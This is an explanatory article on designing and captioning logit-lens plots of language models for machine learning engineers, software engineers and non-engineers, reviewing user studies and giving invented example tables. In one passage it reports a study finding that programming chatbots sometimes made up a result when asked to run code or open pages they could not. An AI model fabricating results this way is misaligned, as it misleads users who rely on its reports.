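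An engineer might also assume that the model uses whatever the lens can decode. Specialists' captions can encourage this assumption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the logit lens as showing which tokens the model is "considering" partway through its computation. *InTraVisTo* (2025), which presents a tool for displaying decoded states, links one error to an incorrect or imprecise representation around layer 29. Such a reading can be a good hypothesis, but an engineer needs to change the state at that layer to test it.

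Finally, engineers might compare numbers on incompatible scales. In the 2020 study, one participant complained that the axes of different charts had different ranges, but many others missed this and misjudged how much each input contributed. Logit-lens plots can lead to the same mistake when their shading shows raw scores. Suppose only two tokens compete. At one layer they score 12 and 11, which gives the first token a probability of 73 percent. At a later layer they score 8 and 4, which gives it 98 percent. The shading would make the first token look less likely at the later layer, even though its probability had risen.

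Layer numbers are hard to compare between models with different numbers of layers. Layer 30 is three quarters of the way through a model with 40 layers, but less than halfway through one with 80. *InTraVisTo* can also use colour to show how large attention's contribution is relative to the incoming state.

### What to put beside the plot

Several additions could make these mistakes less likely. Each has a reason behind it, but nobody in these studies tested them on logit-lens plots.

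The caption should name the model, the exact state that the lens decodes and the normalisation. *InTraVisTo* lets users decode either a layer's output or only the change that attention made, and the two can give different words. An engineer who writes a quick version of the lens might leave out the final normalisation, which can change the top token. With normalisation, the made-up state (6, 2, 6, 2) decodes to "Rome" at 64 percent. Without it, "Italy" scores 10 while "Rome" and "the" score 8, so the top token becomes "Italy" at 79 percent.

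Ranks belong beside the probabilities because they can show changes that are hard to see in the shading. For example, "Rome" might climb from 3,000th place to third while its probability stays below 5 percent. Probabilities are still necessary because a token can rank first with a probability of 4 percent or 93 percent. Showing both for the final answer at every layer also lets the engineer see how close it was when another token ranked first.

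A control prompt shows whether a word's high rank depends on the landmark. If "Italy" also ranks high at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the lens or the sentence pattern may be producing it. A stricter control is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations for such networks. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

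The most direct way to avoid generalising from one prompt is to report results from many. Averaging over positions can also help. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) applied the logit lens to a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers averaged each candidate word's probability over the whole response and excluded words that the model had already written. They knew the secret, so they could check the result. But averages can mislead, because a mean of 30 percent for "Italy" could come from 30 percent on every prompt, or from 90 percent on a third of them and zero on the rest. Reporting how many prompts show the result is often clearer.

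The plot should also come with failures, such as prompts for which the lens shows only fragments of words or the country never appears. Authors naturally choose examples that work, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a review in which one in three papers relied entirely on anecdotal evidence. A random sample of failures would show engineers how the method usually fails. It might also make them more sceptical, and scepticism correlated with higher accuracy in the 2024 experiment, though it may not have caused it.

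A patching result beside the readout can show whether the model uses the information in the readout, a question engineers are otherwise likely to answer for themselves. Even some of the philosophy students who tried the logit lens with Lincroft and colleagues asked for a way to test this. The result should be visible from the start, without clicking a button. Practitioners who could edit a person's details in Google's tool and watch the prediction change scored no better than those with static plots. The sliders in the study of CLIP may have worked better because the interviewer introduced them at the right moment, or because the tasks were easier.

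The caption also has to describe what the patch changed, since most of the engineers who used the sliders misunderstood them. And it shouldn't overstate a positive result. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) points out that a patch's effect can travel through pathways that are normally dormant or that run in parallel. A change in the output therefore doesn't show that the researcher has found the only pathway, or the one the model normally uses.

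### A caption for the Colosseum readout

For this audience, the readout needs two extra columns. Like the original figures, the new ones are invented.

| Layer | Top token | Probability | Rank of "Rome" | Probability of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | the | 0.04 | 310 | under 0.001 |
| 20 | Italy | 0.22 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 30 | Rome | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Output | Rome | 0.93 | 1 | 0.93 |

The caption below also uses invented results:

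> A landmark's country can often be decoded at layer 20 of Model X, which has 40 layers, but changing the country there rarely changes the answer. The table shows one example, "The Colosseum is in the city of", at the last token position. For each row before the output, we applied the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the state after that layer. Probabilities are for the next token. For the control prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", "Italy" is not among the top 100 tokens at layer 20. On 200 landmark prompts, the country outranked the city at layer 20 in 124 cases. In 31 others, neither was in the top ten; five of these, picked at random, appear below. For the 124 prompts, we replaced the country's component of the layer-20 state with another country's. The output became a city in the new country in 18 cases. In the rest, the model may not use the country, or may also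 carry it at other layers or positions.

The result of the intervention comes first because people who settle for a good-enough answer often rely on whatever they notice first. A team that hasn't run the experiment should open with "We have not tested whether the model uses the country" rather than omit this, because many practitioners in the 2020 study made up stories to fill gaps.

The caption is long, and more information can make a plot harder to use. The interactive tools in the 2024 experiment offered more than the static plots and took more effort to use, but did not improve accuracy. If engineers stop reading after two sentences, the control and the failures can move to a linked page, but the opening sentence and the model's name should stay with the plot.

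Engineers are also likely to need the caption every time they encounter the method, not just the first time. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), a study of practitioners who work with text, describes self-reported experts as "perpetual intermediates" who benefit from regular teaching within their everyday tools. A language model could draft the captions, but someone should check them against the data. In Eidt and Feldhus's tool, 9 of 68 statements in the AI-written descriptions of one kind of heatmap failed an automatic check.

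## Software engineers outside machine learning

Software engineers bring useful habits to a logit-lens plot, such as following a short program, stepping through it in a debugger, searching a log, and rerunning a test with one thing changed. But they learned these habits on programs that people wrote, whereas a language model's internal calculations come from training.

In ordinary code, a variable called `country` holds a country because a programmer decided it should. The model's state after layer 20 is a list of thousands of numbers whose meanings nobody chose. Whatever they represent results from training, which adjusted the model until it predicted text well. An engineer who wonders why "Italy" comes out at layer 20 therefore can't look up the line of code responsible. Engineers may also expect the output step to return a single value, as many functions do, rather than a probability for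 every token.

Developers reported similar gaps before language models were in wide use. *Software Developers Learning Machine Learning* (Cai and Guo, 2019) describes a 2018 survey of visitors to the website of TensorFlow.js, a JavaScript toolkit for machine learning. Most of the 645 respondents were developers with little machine learning experience. Of the 232 answers about what had held people back, 42 percent mentioned a lack of conceptual or mathematical knowledge, and only 6 percent mentioned trouble with the programming interface or syntax.

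Many developers have built software on language models, but doing so doesn't seem to teach them how the models behave. *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts* (2024) reports interviews with 20 developers who write prompts as parts of programs. Even those who had written dozens of prompts struggled to form a reliable mental model.

### Four analogies from debugging

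Nobody seems to have recorded how these readers make sense of a logit-lens plot. The four analogies below are guesses based on the tools they use every day.

A **stack trace** lists the function calls that were active when a program failed, and engineers read it to find the line responsible. The plot has a similar order, because layer 20 runs after layer 10 and works on its result. But every layer runs on every prompt, while a stack trace includes only functions the program called. The lens also decodes the word in each row from the running total, not from what that layer returned. An engineer who sees "Rome" on top at layer 30 may conclude that layer 30 stores the fact, when it may only have copied the answer from "Colosseum".

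The lens's output differs from a log of the model's reasoning because a program writes a log entry by executing a statement, while the lens produces its words from outside the model and would produce one for any state. The analogy is tempting because the words come from a real run, in order. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a page from a course on interpretability, gives the example "Miles Davis plays the", which decodes to "thing", "jazz", "horn" and finally "trumpet".

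The course page also gives a harder case, in which a model translates French into Chinese and its middle layers often decode to English. Someone reading a log would conclude that the model translates by way of English. The page lists three rival explanations: the unembedding may favour English because of its training data, the pattern may come from how the model splits words into tokens, or the English words may be by-products that the model never uses.

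A **variable watched in a debugger** is a better analogy, since the lens reads a real state without changing it. However, a debugger shows the variable's value, while the lens shows a lossy summary. The lens works more like a method that converts an object to a string for display, where different objects can produce the same string. For example, the made-up state (6, 2, 6, 2) decodes to "Rome" at 64 percent, and (12, 4, 12, 4) gives the same readout because normalisation removes the difference in size. If the next layer adds (0, 4, 0, 0) to both, the first state becomes (6, 6, 6, 2) and its top token changes to "the", while the second becomes (12, 8, 12, 4) and its top token is still "Rome".

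Someone used to debuggers might also see "Italy" followed by "Rome" and assume the second value replaced the first. Each layer adds to the state, which is closer to `state += change` than to an assignment, so whatever decoded as "Italy" may still be there at layer 30.

**Changing a value at a breakpoint** is a good description of activation patching. Engineers are right to think of it as changing one thing and comparing the outputs, but that one thing contains more than they might expect. Patching the state at "of" to test "Italy" is like replacing an entire object to test one of its fields. If the output stays "Rome", later layers may have gotten the country from another position.

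Each of these questions should catch a reader who has taken one of the analogies too far:

| Analogy | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stack trace | "Rome" is the top token at layer 30 but not at layer 20. Does layer 30 store the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome? | Impossible to tell. Other layers may have supplied it, perhaps from an earlier position |
| Log | For the same layer-20 state, a different lens gives "Rome" instead of "Italy". What has changed in the model's calculation? | Nothing |
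| Watched variable | "Italy" is no longer the top token at layer 30. Has the model discarded the country? | Impossible to tell. It may still be in the state, or even second in the ranking |
| Breakpoint | You replace the layer-20 state at "of" with the one from the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the output stays "Rome". Does this show that the model ignores the country? | No. Later layers may get it from elsewhere |

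### What studies of developers found

No published study appears to have tested software engineers outside machine learning on logit-lens plots. The nearest evidence is about how programmers use token probabilities. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 employees of a large technology company ten minutes to repair each of three faulty pieces of Python code written by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI.

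One piece of code had no highlights. Another had highlights on tokens to which Codex had assigned a probability below about 0.69. The third had highlights on tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed when repairing the same code. The researchers randomized which piece had which highlights.

| Highlights | Average minutes | Unit tests passed | Rated usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) |
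|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 | 38.3% | – |
| Low-probability tokens | 9.58 | 30.0% | 2.93 |
| Tokens that others had changed | 8.61 | 50.0% | 3.92 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens brought no measurable benefit. Participants were significantly faster with highlights based on other programmers' changes than with those based on probability, though the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The highlights based on programmers' changes were close to an answer key, so they show how much good highlights could help rather than what a tool could do with new code.

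Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that a low probability often means that several tokens would work. For instance, a model can't give a high probability to any one name for a new variable, but a programmer who sees the name highlighted may take it as a sign of a bug. In a task about converting numbers to base 7, the low-probability highlights fell on correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`, while the actual bug was a stray "0".

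An engineer could also mistake the 0.22 beside "Italy" for a sign that something is going wrong at layer 20. Even in the final output, a low probability may not indicate a fault. For example, "Rome", "Italy" and "the" are all good continuations of "The Colosseum is in", so they would have to share the probability.

Two studies of explanations for code-writing models collected opinions from 37 people each but didn't test whether they understood the explanations. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), participants saw prompts and programs with the most influential parts highlighted. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. But participants judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted parts seemed the most important to them, so this rating measures how plausible the highlights looked. One participant worried about accepting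 code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others. Only about 19 percent of participants worked in industry.

Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, asked students and researchers which tokens had led a small model to its prediction, then compared their choices with those of an automatic method. For code completion, the overlap was 0.074 on a scale where 1 means identical choices. If a person and the method each picked ten tokens, they would have one or two in common. So a logit-lens readout is no more trustworthy for matching what an engineer expected the model to use.

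In the same study, 78 percent of participants found the explanations of code completion informative, but only 52 percent found the graphics easy to read. The researchers sought participants with machine learning experience, so software engineers without it might find such graphics even harder to read.

There is also evidence that people who use chatbots for programming misjudge what the chatbots can do. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 conversations about Python from 2023 and 2024. In 450 of them, about 4 percent, a prompt relied on an ability the assistant lacked, such as opening web pages, running code or remembering earlier sessions. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations, and it sometimes made up a result. The users were anonymous, and some may have been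 students or people testing the assistant's limits, so the figure isn't an error rate for professional engineers.

### Changes to the plot

Nobody has tested any of these changes on logit-lens plots with this audience, but some have indirect support.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Pseudocode for the lens | Inferred; some developers in Cai and Guo's survey asked for less theory and more code |
| Typed and labelled axes | Inferred from how easily people confuse scores with probabilities |
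| A runnable example | Inferred; one developer in the survey praised small demos that could be edited and run, but nobody measured their effect |
| Two prompts compared as a code diff | Inferred from engineers' familiarity with diffs |
| A statement of what the plot cannot debug | Inferred from the mistaken expectations that O'Brien and colleagues found |

The pseudocode can be very short:

```
state = embed(tokens)               # a list of numbers for each position
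for layer in layers:
    state = state + layer(state)    # the layer adds a change
    readout = softmax(unembed(final_norm(state)))   # lens only
    show(readout)                                   # lens only
output = softmax(unembed(final_norm(state)))
```

Deleting the two lines marked "lens only" doesn't change the model's answer, because no later line uses `readout`. Pointing this out is probably the quickest way to show an engineer why the plot isn't a log. Engineers may copy the code, so it should include `final_norm`, which the formula on Northeastern University's course page leaves out.

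The label for a cell should give its type, such as "most likely next token after this layer, with its probability from 0 to 1". The position axis needs a note that the cell for "city" predicts the token after "city". mlxterp's *Tutorial 1*, a lesson on the logit lens for users of a Python library, uses logits as scores but calls them probabilities in a code comment and plots them as "confidence" in an exercise. Separate types for logits and probabilities would prevent this mix-up.

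The programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, which can distract people who are editing code. But someone comparing layers needs the numbers, so one compromise is to shade the full grid and print probabilities in only a few cells.

The tutorial could also serve as the runnable example, since it applies the lens to a small Llama model, but engineers should check its code before relying on it. One function finds the first layer at which the expected answer ranks top. It accepts any token that contains the expected text, so a search for "Rome" would also accept "Chrome". A good example should come with three tests:

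- The lens reading at the last layer matches the model's output.
- Replacing a state with itself changes nothing.
- Replacing the last layer's state at the last position with the one from the Eiffel Tower prompt gives exactly that prompt's output.

These tests are useful because, as Lincroft and colleagues point out, a learner who sees a patch change nothing can't tell whether the result is informative or caused by a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool. If all three tests pass, a broken tool is much less likely.

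A diff of two prompts could look like this, again with invented numbers:

```
- The Colosseum is in the city of
+ The Eiffel Tower is in the city of

  layer 10    the       0.04
- layer 20    Italy     0.22
+ layer 20    France    0.25
- layer 30    Rome      0.61
+ layer 30    Paris     0.66
- output      Rome      0.93
+ output      Paris     0.95
```

The second prompt is a control, like the one in the caption for machine learning engineers, but the layout makes the comparison easy to see. Software engineers need a warning about the line for layer 10, because an unmarked line in a code diff is identical in both versions, whereas here two different states may both decode to "the". The states are guaranteed to match only at positions before the prompts diverge, which here is just the first word, "The".

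Finally, the plot should come with a statement of what it can't help debug. It can't reveal a fault in the software around the model, such as a badly assembled prompt, a failed search or the wrong settings. O'Brien and colleagues relied on the published configuration and source code of the assistant in their study to find out what it could do. The code sent the model only the messages and some settings, with no tools for browsing or running programs. A plot of the model's layers could not have shown this. A plot made with an open model also doesn't explain the answers of a different model that the engineer calls through an interface.

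### A caption for the Colosseum readout

This caption goes with the original four-row readout and uses the same invented test results as the caption for machine learning engineers:

> This table shows one run of Model X on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". After layers 10, 20 and 30, we applied the model's output step early and printed the most likely next token. The model does not use these printed words. "Italy 0.22" means that Italy has a probability of 0.22 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.78; it is not an error or a warning. On 124 landmark prompts where the country outranked the city at layer 20, we swapped in another country at that layer. The answer changed to a city in the new country in only 18 cases, so we don't treat "Italy" as a step the model needs. The table doesn't show whether Model X will be right about other landmarks, but you can check that by testing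 its answers on the landmarks your product needs. It also doesn't show faults in your prompt template, search results or settings. The linked script reproduces the table and lets you try other prompts.

The caption starts with testing because a software engineer usually has to decide whether to build on the model and what checks to add. It leaves out the rank of "Rome", which matters more to someone choosing the next experiment. The script should print the caption's first two sentences above its output, since engineers may run it without rereading the caption.

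## Readers who are not engineers

Non-engineers seem to be the only audience that researchers have watched using the logit lens. Some machine learning engineers read a plot correctly but conclude too much from it. Someone who has never heard of layers can misread the plot itself, because nothing in the grid looks like the chatbot they know. Most of the evidence comes from studies of PatchLens, the browser tool for the logit lens and activation patching. Its developers ran a workshop before designing it, a pilot of the first complete version, and a trial with 61 people.

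### Thirteen philosophers and a heatmap

At a summer school on AI, Lincroft and colleagues gave thirteen philosophy graduate students a programming notebook that applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B and showed the results as heatmaps. After a tutorial, the students investigated their own questions. Ten of the thirteen said they were "slightly" or "not at all" familiar with heatmaps. They struggled to connect the plot with the residual stream, and several asked for a more direct, token-by-token display.

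Even so, nine of the ten students who finished found something potentially interesting in their own prompts, such as the near-rhymes and the unexpected "steward". Noticing an odd word doesn't take much fluency with heatmaps. The students could write single prompts but had trouble designing a set that would show whether a pattern held. One student produced so many variants that there wasn't time to look at all the graphs.

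The model's habit of predicting a token at every position confused them more than anything else about it. In a full grid for the Colosseum prompt, nine of the ten final predictions are guesses at tokens the prompt already contains. This looks pointless or broken to someone who knows chatbots as programs that reply once per message. The model does it because it runs the same calculation at every position, and later positions use the states computed at earlier ones. An unplanned discussion of this took up much of the session, and one student called it "really, really helpful".

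Several students also doubted that the lens could help with their questions, because the workshop used a base model, which only continues text and has not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

Afterwards, most students said they understood more about how models produce text, but some felt less able to explain it. One with a background in computer science wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a more realistic self-assessment, since the same students were making competent observations. That may be right, but the students who lost confidence had started out the most confident, and ratings near the top of a scale have little room to rise. Several students also said they trusted the lens because of their conversations with the workshop's leaders, not anything in its output.

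### From heatmap to tool

The version of PatchLens in the later trial works like this:

1. Welcome slides explain that the model on the screen differs from an assistant such as ChatGPT.
2. The learner runs a ready-made prompt and gets a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Arrows between the cells trace the residual stream.
3. Clicking on a cell opens a list of the ten highest-ranked tokens. The grid also highlights the earlier positions and layers that could have influenced that cell.
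4. To patch, the learner drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's at the same layer. A third grid shows the new run and marks the cells that changed.
5. The learner then tries a new prompt. Hints are available on request, and they range from where to look to a complete working setup.

The tutorial has nine units with 18 prompts, all of which the developers checked in advance for interpretable results. Notes beside each view explain what it shows and what it doesn't, because Lincroft and colleagues expect readers to miss a caveat placed anywhere else. They concede that the tool only partly does this for the limits of a single patch.

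Ten philosophy students from a later summer school had used an earlier version for two hours, with a worksheet and a short introduction from an instructor. Nine filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Their scores averaged 51.9, well below the usual benchmark of 68, and ranged from 32.5 to 75. Students couldn't navigate the tool without outside help, and several had forgotten the difference between the lens and patching. Two lost confidence in the tool when a stray space at the end of a prompt produced misleading output.

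The developers responded with a walkthrough inside the tool, links to explanations of each concept, and automatic removal of stray spaces. Two students had also found the screen crowded, but the developers kept it dense so that learners could see the progression across layers at a glance. In the trial, 19 percent of PatchLens users complained about the layout. The usability score rose from 51.9 to 59.1, still below the benchmark. The rise doesn't show that the changes worked, because the scores came from different kinds of people in different settings.

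The arrows, the clickable lists and the tutorial changed, but the new grid keeps much of the old heatmap, including layers on one axis, positions on the other and shading for probability. So it isn't surprising that some people still found the grid hard to read.

### The trial with 61 people

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a popular teaching tool. *Transformer Explainer* animates how text flows through the parts of GPT-2 and lets people edit the prompt and change settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the output is. It doesn't include the logit lens or patching.

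The participants had no formal background in AI but were at least moderately interested in it. Their median age was 38, and 52 of the 61 used generative AI several times a week or more. The screening didn't exclude programmers, so some may have been software engineers. Each person used one randomly chosen tool, then answered questions about it and about how language models work.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
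|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 people | 1 person |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| Complained of jargon or missing background | 9% | 45% |
| Had trouble using the controls | 34% | 10% |
| Had trouble interpreting the display | 38% | 24% |

PatchLens users answered 57 percent of the questions correctly and users of the other tool 67 percent, but the two groups rated their understanding about equally. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher also tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. Participants rated themselves right after the test, which may have made their ratings more realistic. Still, a team choosing between the tools on these ratings alone would have missed the difference in scores.

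The clearest difference was that PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. This is partly because PatchLens displays no grid until someone runs a prompt and its tutorial suggests trying new ones, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded. Many PatchLens users kept the form of a tutorial prompt and changed its content. For example, "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is" became a prompt about a favourite pet. A tutorial for the Colosseum plot could include a control prompt, which learners might then adapt for other landmarks.

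PatchLens users also reported less mental demand. Across all pairings of one person from each group, the PatchLens user gave the lower rating more often than the higher one, by 38 percentage points. The two tutorials covered different material, so lower demand doesn't necessarily mean better teaching. PatchLens introduces "token" and "next-token prediction" but almost none of the field's other vocabulary, while Transformer Explainer names embeddings, attention heads and weights. This difference in vocabulary probably explains most of the difference in complaints about jargon, although the complaint figures reflect only what people chose to mention in short written answers.

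Some users who praised PatchLens may have misread it. One liked seeing "all of the possibilities the AI ran through to create a response", and another liked the breakdown of "how the AI thinks about each following word". Lincroft and colleagues count such comments as evidence that the tool made the model's process visible. Nobody asked these users what they meant, but if they meant the words at intermediate layers, they mistook the lens's readings for options that the model considered.

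### Why the test scores settle so little

On average, PatchLens users answered 1.22 fewer questions correctly than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. The data are consistent with a large advantage for Transformer Explainer, no difference, or a very small advantage for PatchLens. Transformer Explainer users scored higher in every version of the analysis, so it is probably the better tool on this test, but the study was too small to be sure.

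The wording of one question also favoured Transformer Explainer. The question asked what changes inside a model when a user adds three labelled film reviews to a prompt. The right answer was that the model takes the reviews as input and "its weights are not changed". Transformer Explainer uses the word "weights" but the PatchLens tutorial does not, so a PatchLens user could have understood the idea but not recognised the answer. Without that question, the difference shrinks to 0.91 out of 12.

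The groups also differed before they started. Transformer Explainer users were more interested in learning about AI, while PatchLens users followed more media coverage of AI and used AI somewhat more often. These differences could have affected the scores, but adjusting for two of the three measures left the gap almost unchanged, at 1.28 questions. The researchers' decision to exclude six people had a larger effect, since including them cuts the gap to 0.54 questions. Four of the six had used PatchLens, and three of those four had changed their answers about their AI background to get into the study.

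Nobody took the test before using a tool, because the session was short and people might have learned from the questions what to look for. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but groups of about 30 can easily differ in what they already know, and the researchers couldn't correct for that without an earlier test. After the usual correction for guessing among four options, the scores correspond to knowing about 43 percent of the answers with PatchLens and 55 percent with Transformer Explainer. The researchers can't tell how much of this anyone learned from the tools, because some people may have known as much before they began.

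None of the 13 test questions was about a logit-lens plot, which is a bigger limitation for anyone designing one. The questions covered topics such as what a chatbot takes as input and why it states false things confidently. Participants did not have to read a cell, interpret a patch or say what can't be concluded from the lens. People without an AI background can evidently operate the lens on a 70-billion-parameter model, but the trial doesn't show whether they understood what they saw.

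### Tutorials that raise confidence

Transformer Explainer did well in its developers' own evaluation, published in 2026. Cho and colleagues recruited 90 people who said they knew little about generative AI, although 30 percent had a background in computer science or information technology. Each person spent up to 45 minutes studying either the tool, a blog post or a video, then took a seven-question quiz. Those who used the tool got 73.3 percent right, significantly more than either other group.

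The people who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as those who used the tool, but scored about as low on the quiz as those who read the blog post. One of them rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted in the quiz to not remembering the details. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can create an illusion of understanding. This is another reason to be wary when readers praise a fluent caption.

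Their result also has weaknesses. They excluded 38 of the 128 people who started, some for failing simple questions about the material. Excluding people for failing those questions removes inattentive people, but it may also remove those who found the material hardest. Like Lincroft and colleagues, they tested people only once, immediately after the session.

In an earlier test with 145 people, some didn't know where to look first, so the developers added step-by-step cards that explain one concept at a time and highlight the matching part of the display. Users in the later study rated these cards the most helpful feature. No group used the tool without them, so the cards' effect on the scores is unknown.

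*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) tested interactive tutorials on four topics with 605 people, with less encouraging results. For each topic, one group used the interactive version, one read the same content as a PDF, and one had no tutorial. Scores rose on fairness, diversity and data, but fell in all three groups on language models.

Scores may have fallen after the tutorial because the questions changed. Before it, people answered questions about a model that summarises scientific papers, and afterwards about a lawyer who uses a chatbot to write a legal brief. If the second set was harder, scores would fall whatever people had learned, and they did fall even among people who had learned nothing in between. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that language models are harder to grasp because they work with probabilities, and that learners may need guided examples.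 The change in questions is a simpler explanation, so the study is weak evidence for that need, although Lincroft and colleagues cite it in support of their own guided examples.

The final scores on language models were similar, at 66 percent with the interactive tutorial, 68 percent with the PDF and 63 percent with no tutorial. Yet people's ratings of their own AI literacy rose by 0.21 points on a five-point scale after the interactive tutorial and by 0.15 after the PDF. The rise of 0.08 among people with no tutorial was not significant.

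Explanations of single answers can have a similar effect. In Hong and Roth's study, 28 people predicted how a language model would answer altered questions. When they saw the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. A non-engineer who feels much surer after reading a caption may be only slightly more likely to be right.

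### How people read coloured words

A logit-lens grid uses shading to show probability, and people read shaded words less consistently than designers might expect. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 online workers 150 short reviews each. Red shading marked how much each word had supposedly influenced a model's judgement of the review. For each review, the workers rated how important one word was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

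The researchers had chosen the shades at random, so the ratings should have depended only on colour. Colour had by far the strongest effect, but people also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, probably because the coloured area was larger. The same shade got lower ratings in longer sentences, and higher ones when other words in the sentence were paler. Words with strong emotional meaning also got higher ratings, which suggests that people were partly rating what they would have found important. One worker described doing this with a full stop: "I choose a 3, even though the AI coded it as red color."

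A repeat of the study in German, with 25 people and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) later found that the importance shown for nearby words also changed how people understood a word's importance.

Schuff and colleagues then tried two remedies with 60 new participants. Replacing the shading with a small bar chart removed the effect of word length but not most of the other effects. Adjusting the shades to cancel the predicted errors stopped ratings from drifting as people saw more sentences, but it distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

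Similar errors seem likely with the logit lens. The cell for "Italy" (22 percent) would look dark beside the one for "the" (4 percent) and pale beside the one for "Rome" (93 percent). Readers may also think a familiar word such as "Italy" is more important than a fragment such as "vah" with the same probability, because they can see why a person would think of Italy. Shading the whole cell should at least keep word length from affecting readers' judgments, since all cells are the same size.

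People who read the shading correctly may still not know how to interpret a list of words. In the user study for *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants first saw only the words that had led a model to its prediction. When they couldn't make sense of the words, they ignored them or made up reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour. After they received descriptions of possible language patterns behind the words, eight participants began to reason about those patterns. Non-engineers probably need a sentence that interprets the Colosseum readout, as long as the evidence supports that interpretation.

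### What to change for this audience

No study has compared two versions of a logit-lens plot with non-engineers. PatchLens and Transformer Explainer differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which feature helped, and nobody tested PatchLens against the old heatmap. The evidence for any individual change is therefore indirect.

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Replace or explain technical terms | Tested on summaries of psychology research |
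| State the limits beside the result | Tested as a chatbot's answers about other charts, but not as a caption |
| Use bars instead of shading | Tested on highlighted words, with mixed results |
| Begin with guided examples | Part of both teaching tools, but nobody tested it separately |
| Click to read a cell and drag to patch it | Part of PatchLens, but nobody tested it separately |
| Print the probability in each cell | Inferred from how people misjudge shading |
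| Show only the last position | Inferred from the confusion at the workshop |
| Write "halfway through" instead of "layer 20" | Inferred from complaints about jargon |
| Avoid saying that the model "thinks" | Tested for its effect on opinions about AI, but not on understanding |

The best evidence on wording comes from outside interpretability. *How to Put It Plainly?* (Kerwer, Stoll and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised studies of plain-language summaries of psychology research, each with more than 2,000 people. The results supported explaining or replacing technical terms. Too much statistical detail worsened readers' experience, measured by how accessible, understandable and useful they found the summaries. Because these ratings measure satisfaction, they support keeping statistics short but don't prove that readers understand a caption less when it includes them.

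The most relevant evidence on explaining limits is Xuan and colleagues' 2026 experiment, in which a chatbot that stated a chart's limits helped people recognise them. A caption can't respond to questions, so its effect may well be smaller. But it can still address the question that most readers of the Colosseum plot are likely to have, which is whether the model went from the country to the city.

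The advice against "thinks" has less support than one might expect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people articles describing AI in either human or neutral terms. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made no substantial difference to the 815 participants' opinions on matters such as losing control of AI or its effect on jobs. A text about the dangers of AI did change opinions, so the survey could detect a shift.

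Hou and colleagues measured opinions after a single reading and didn't test what people took the words to mean. There is still good reason to avoid "the model is thinking about Italy" in a caption, because it overstates what the readout shows. But replacing one verb may not prevent over-interpretation.

Showing only the last position removes nine rows that confuse newcomers. This suits an auditor who has to judge one claim about "Rome", but someone who wants to learn how language models work needs those rows. The philosophy student who valued the long discussion would also have missed it. For readers who want to learn, an interactive grid with guided examples is better than a short table.

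### The Colosseum table without layers

For a non-engineer, the four rows could look like this. Model X has 40 layers, so layers 10, 20 and 30 are described as a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model.

| Point in the calculation | Top-ranked next word | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | the | 4% |
| Halfway | Italy | 22% |
| Three quarters of the way through | Rome | 61% |
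| The end (the model's actual prediction) | Rome | 93% |

The caption uses the same invented test results as the captions for engineers:

> You can sum up this table by saying: "Model X predicted 'Rome'. Researchers could read 'Italy' partway through the calculation, but they don't know whether the prediction depended on it." A language model writes by predicting what comes next. We gave Model X the words "The Colosseum is in the city of", and it gave "Rome" a 93 percent chance of being the next word. A model can give a false answer just as high a chance, so the 93 percent isn't the chance that the statement is true. The first three rows are readings we took before the calculation finished. The model doesn't use these readings or show them to anyone. Halfway through, "Italy" ranked first, but with only a 22 percent chance. To test whether the country matters, we swapped in a different one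 at that stage of the calculation for 124 similar sentences. The answer changed to a city in the new country in only 18. This table covers one sentence, so it doesn't show whether Model X gets other facts right.

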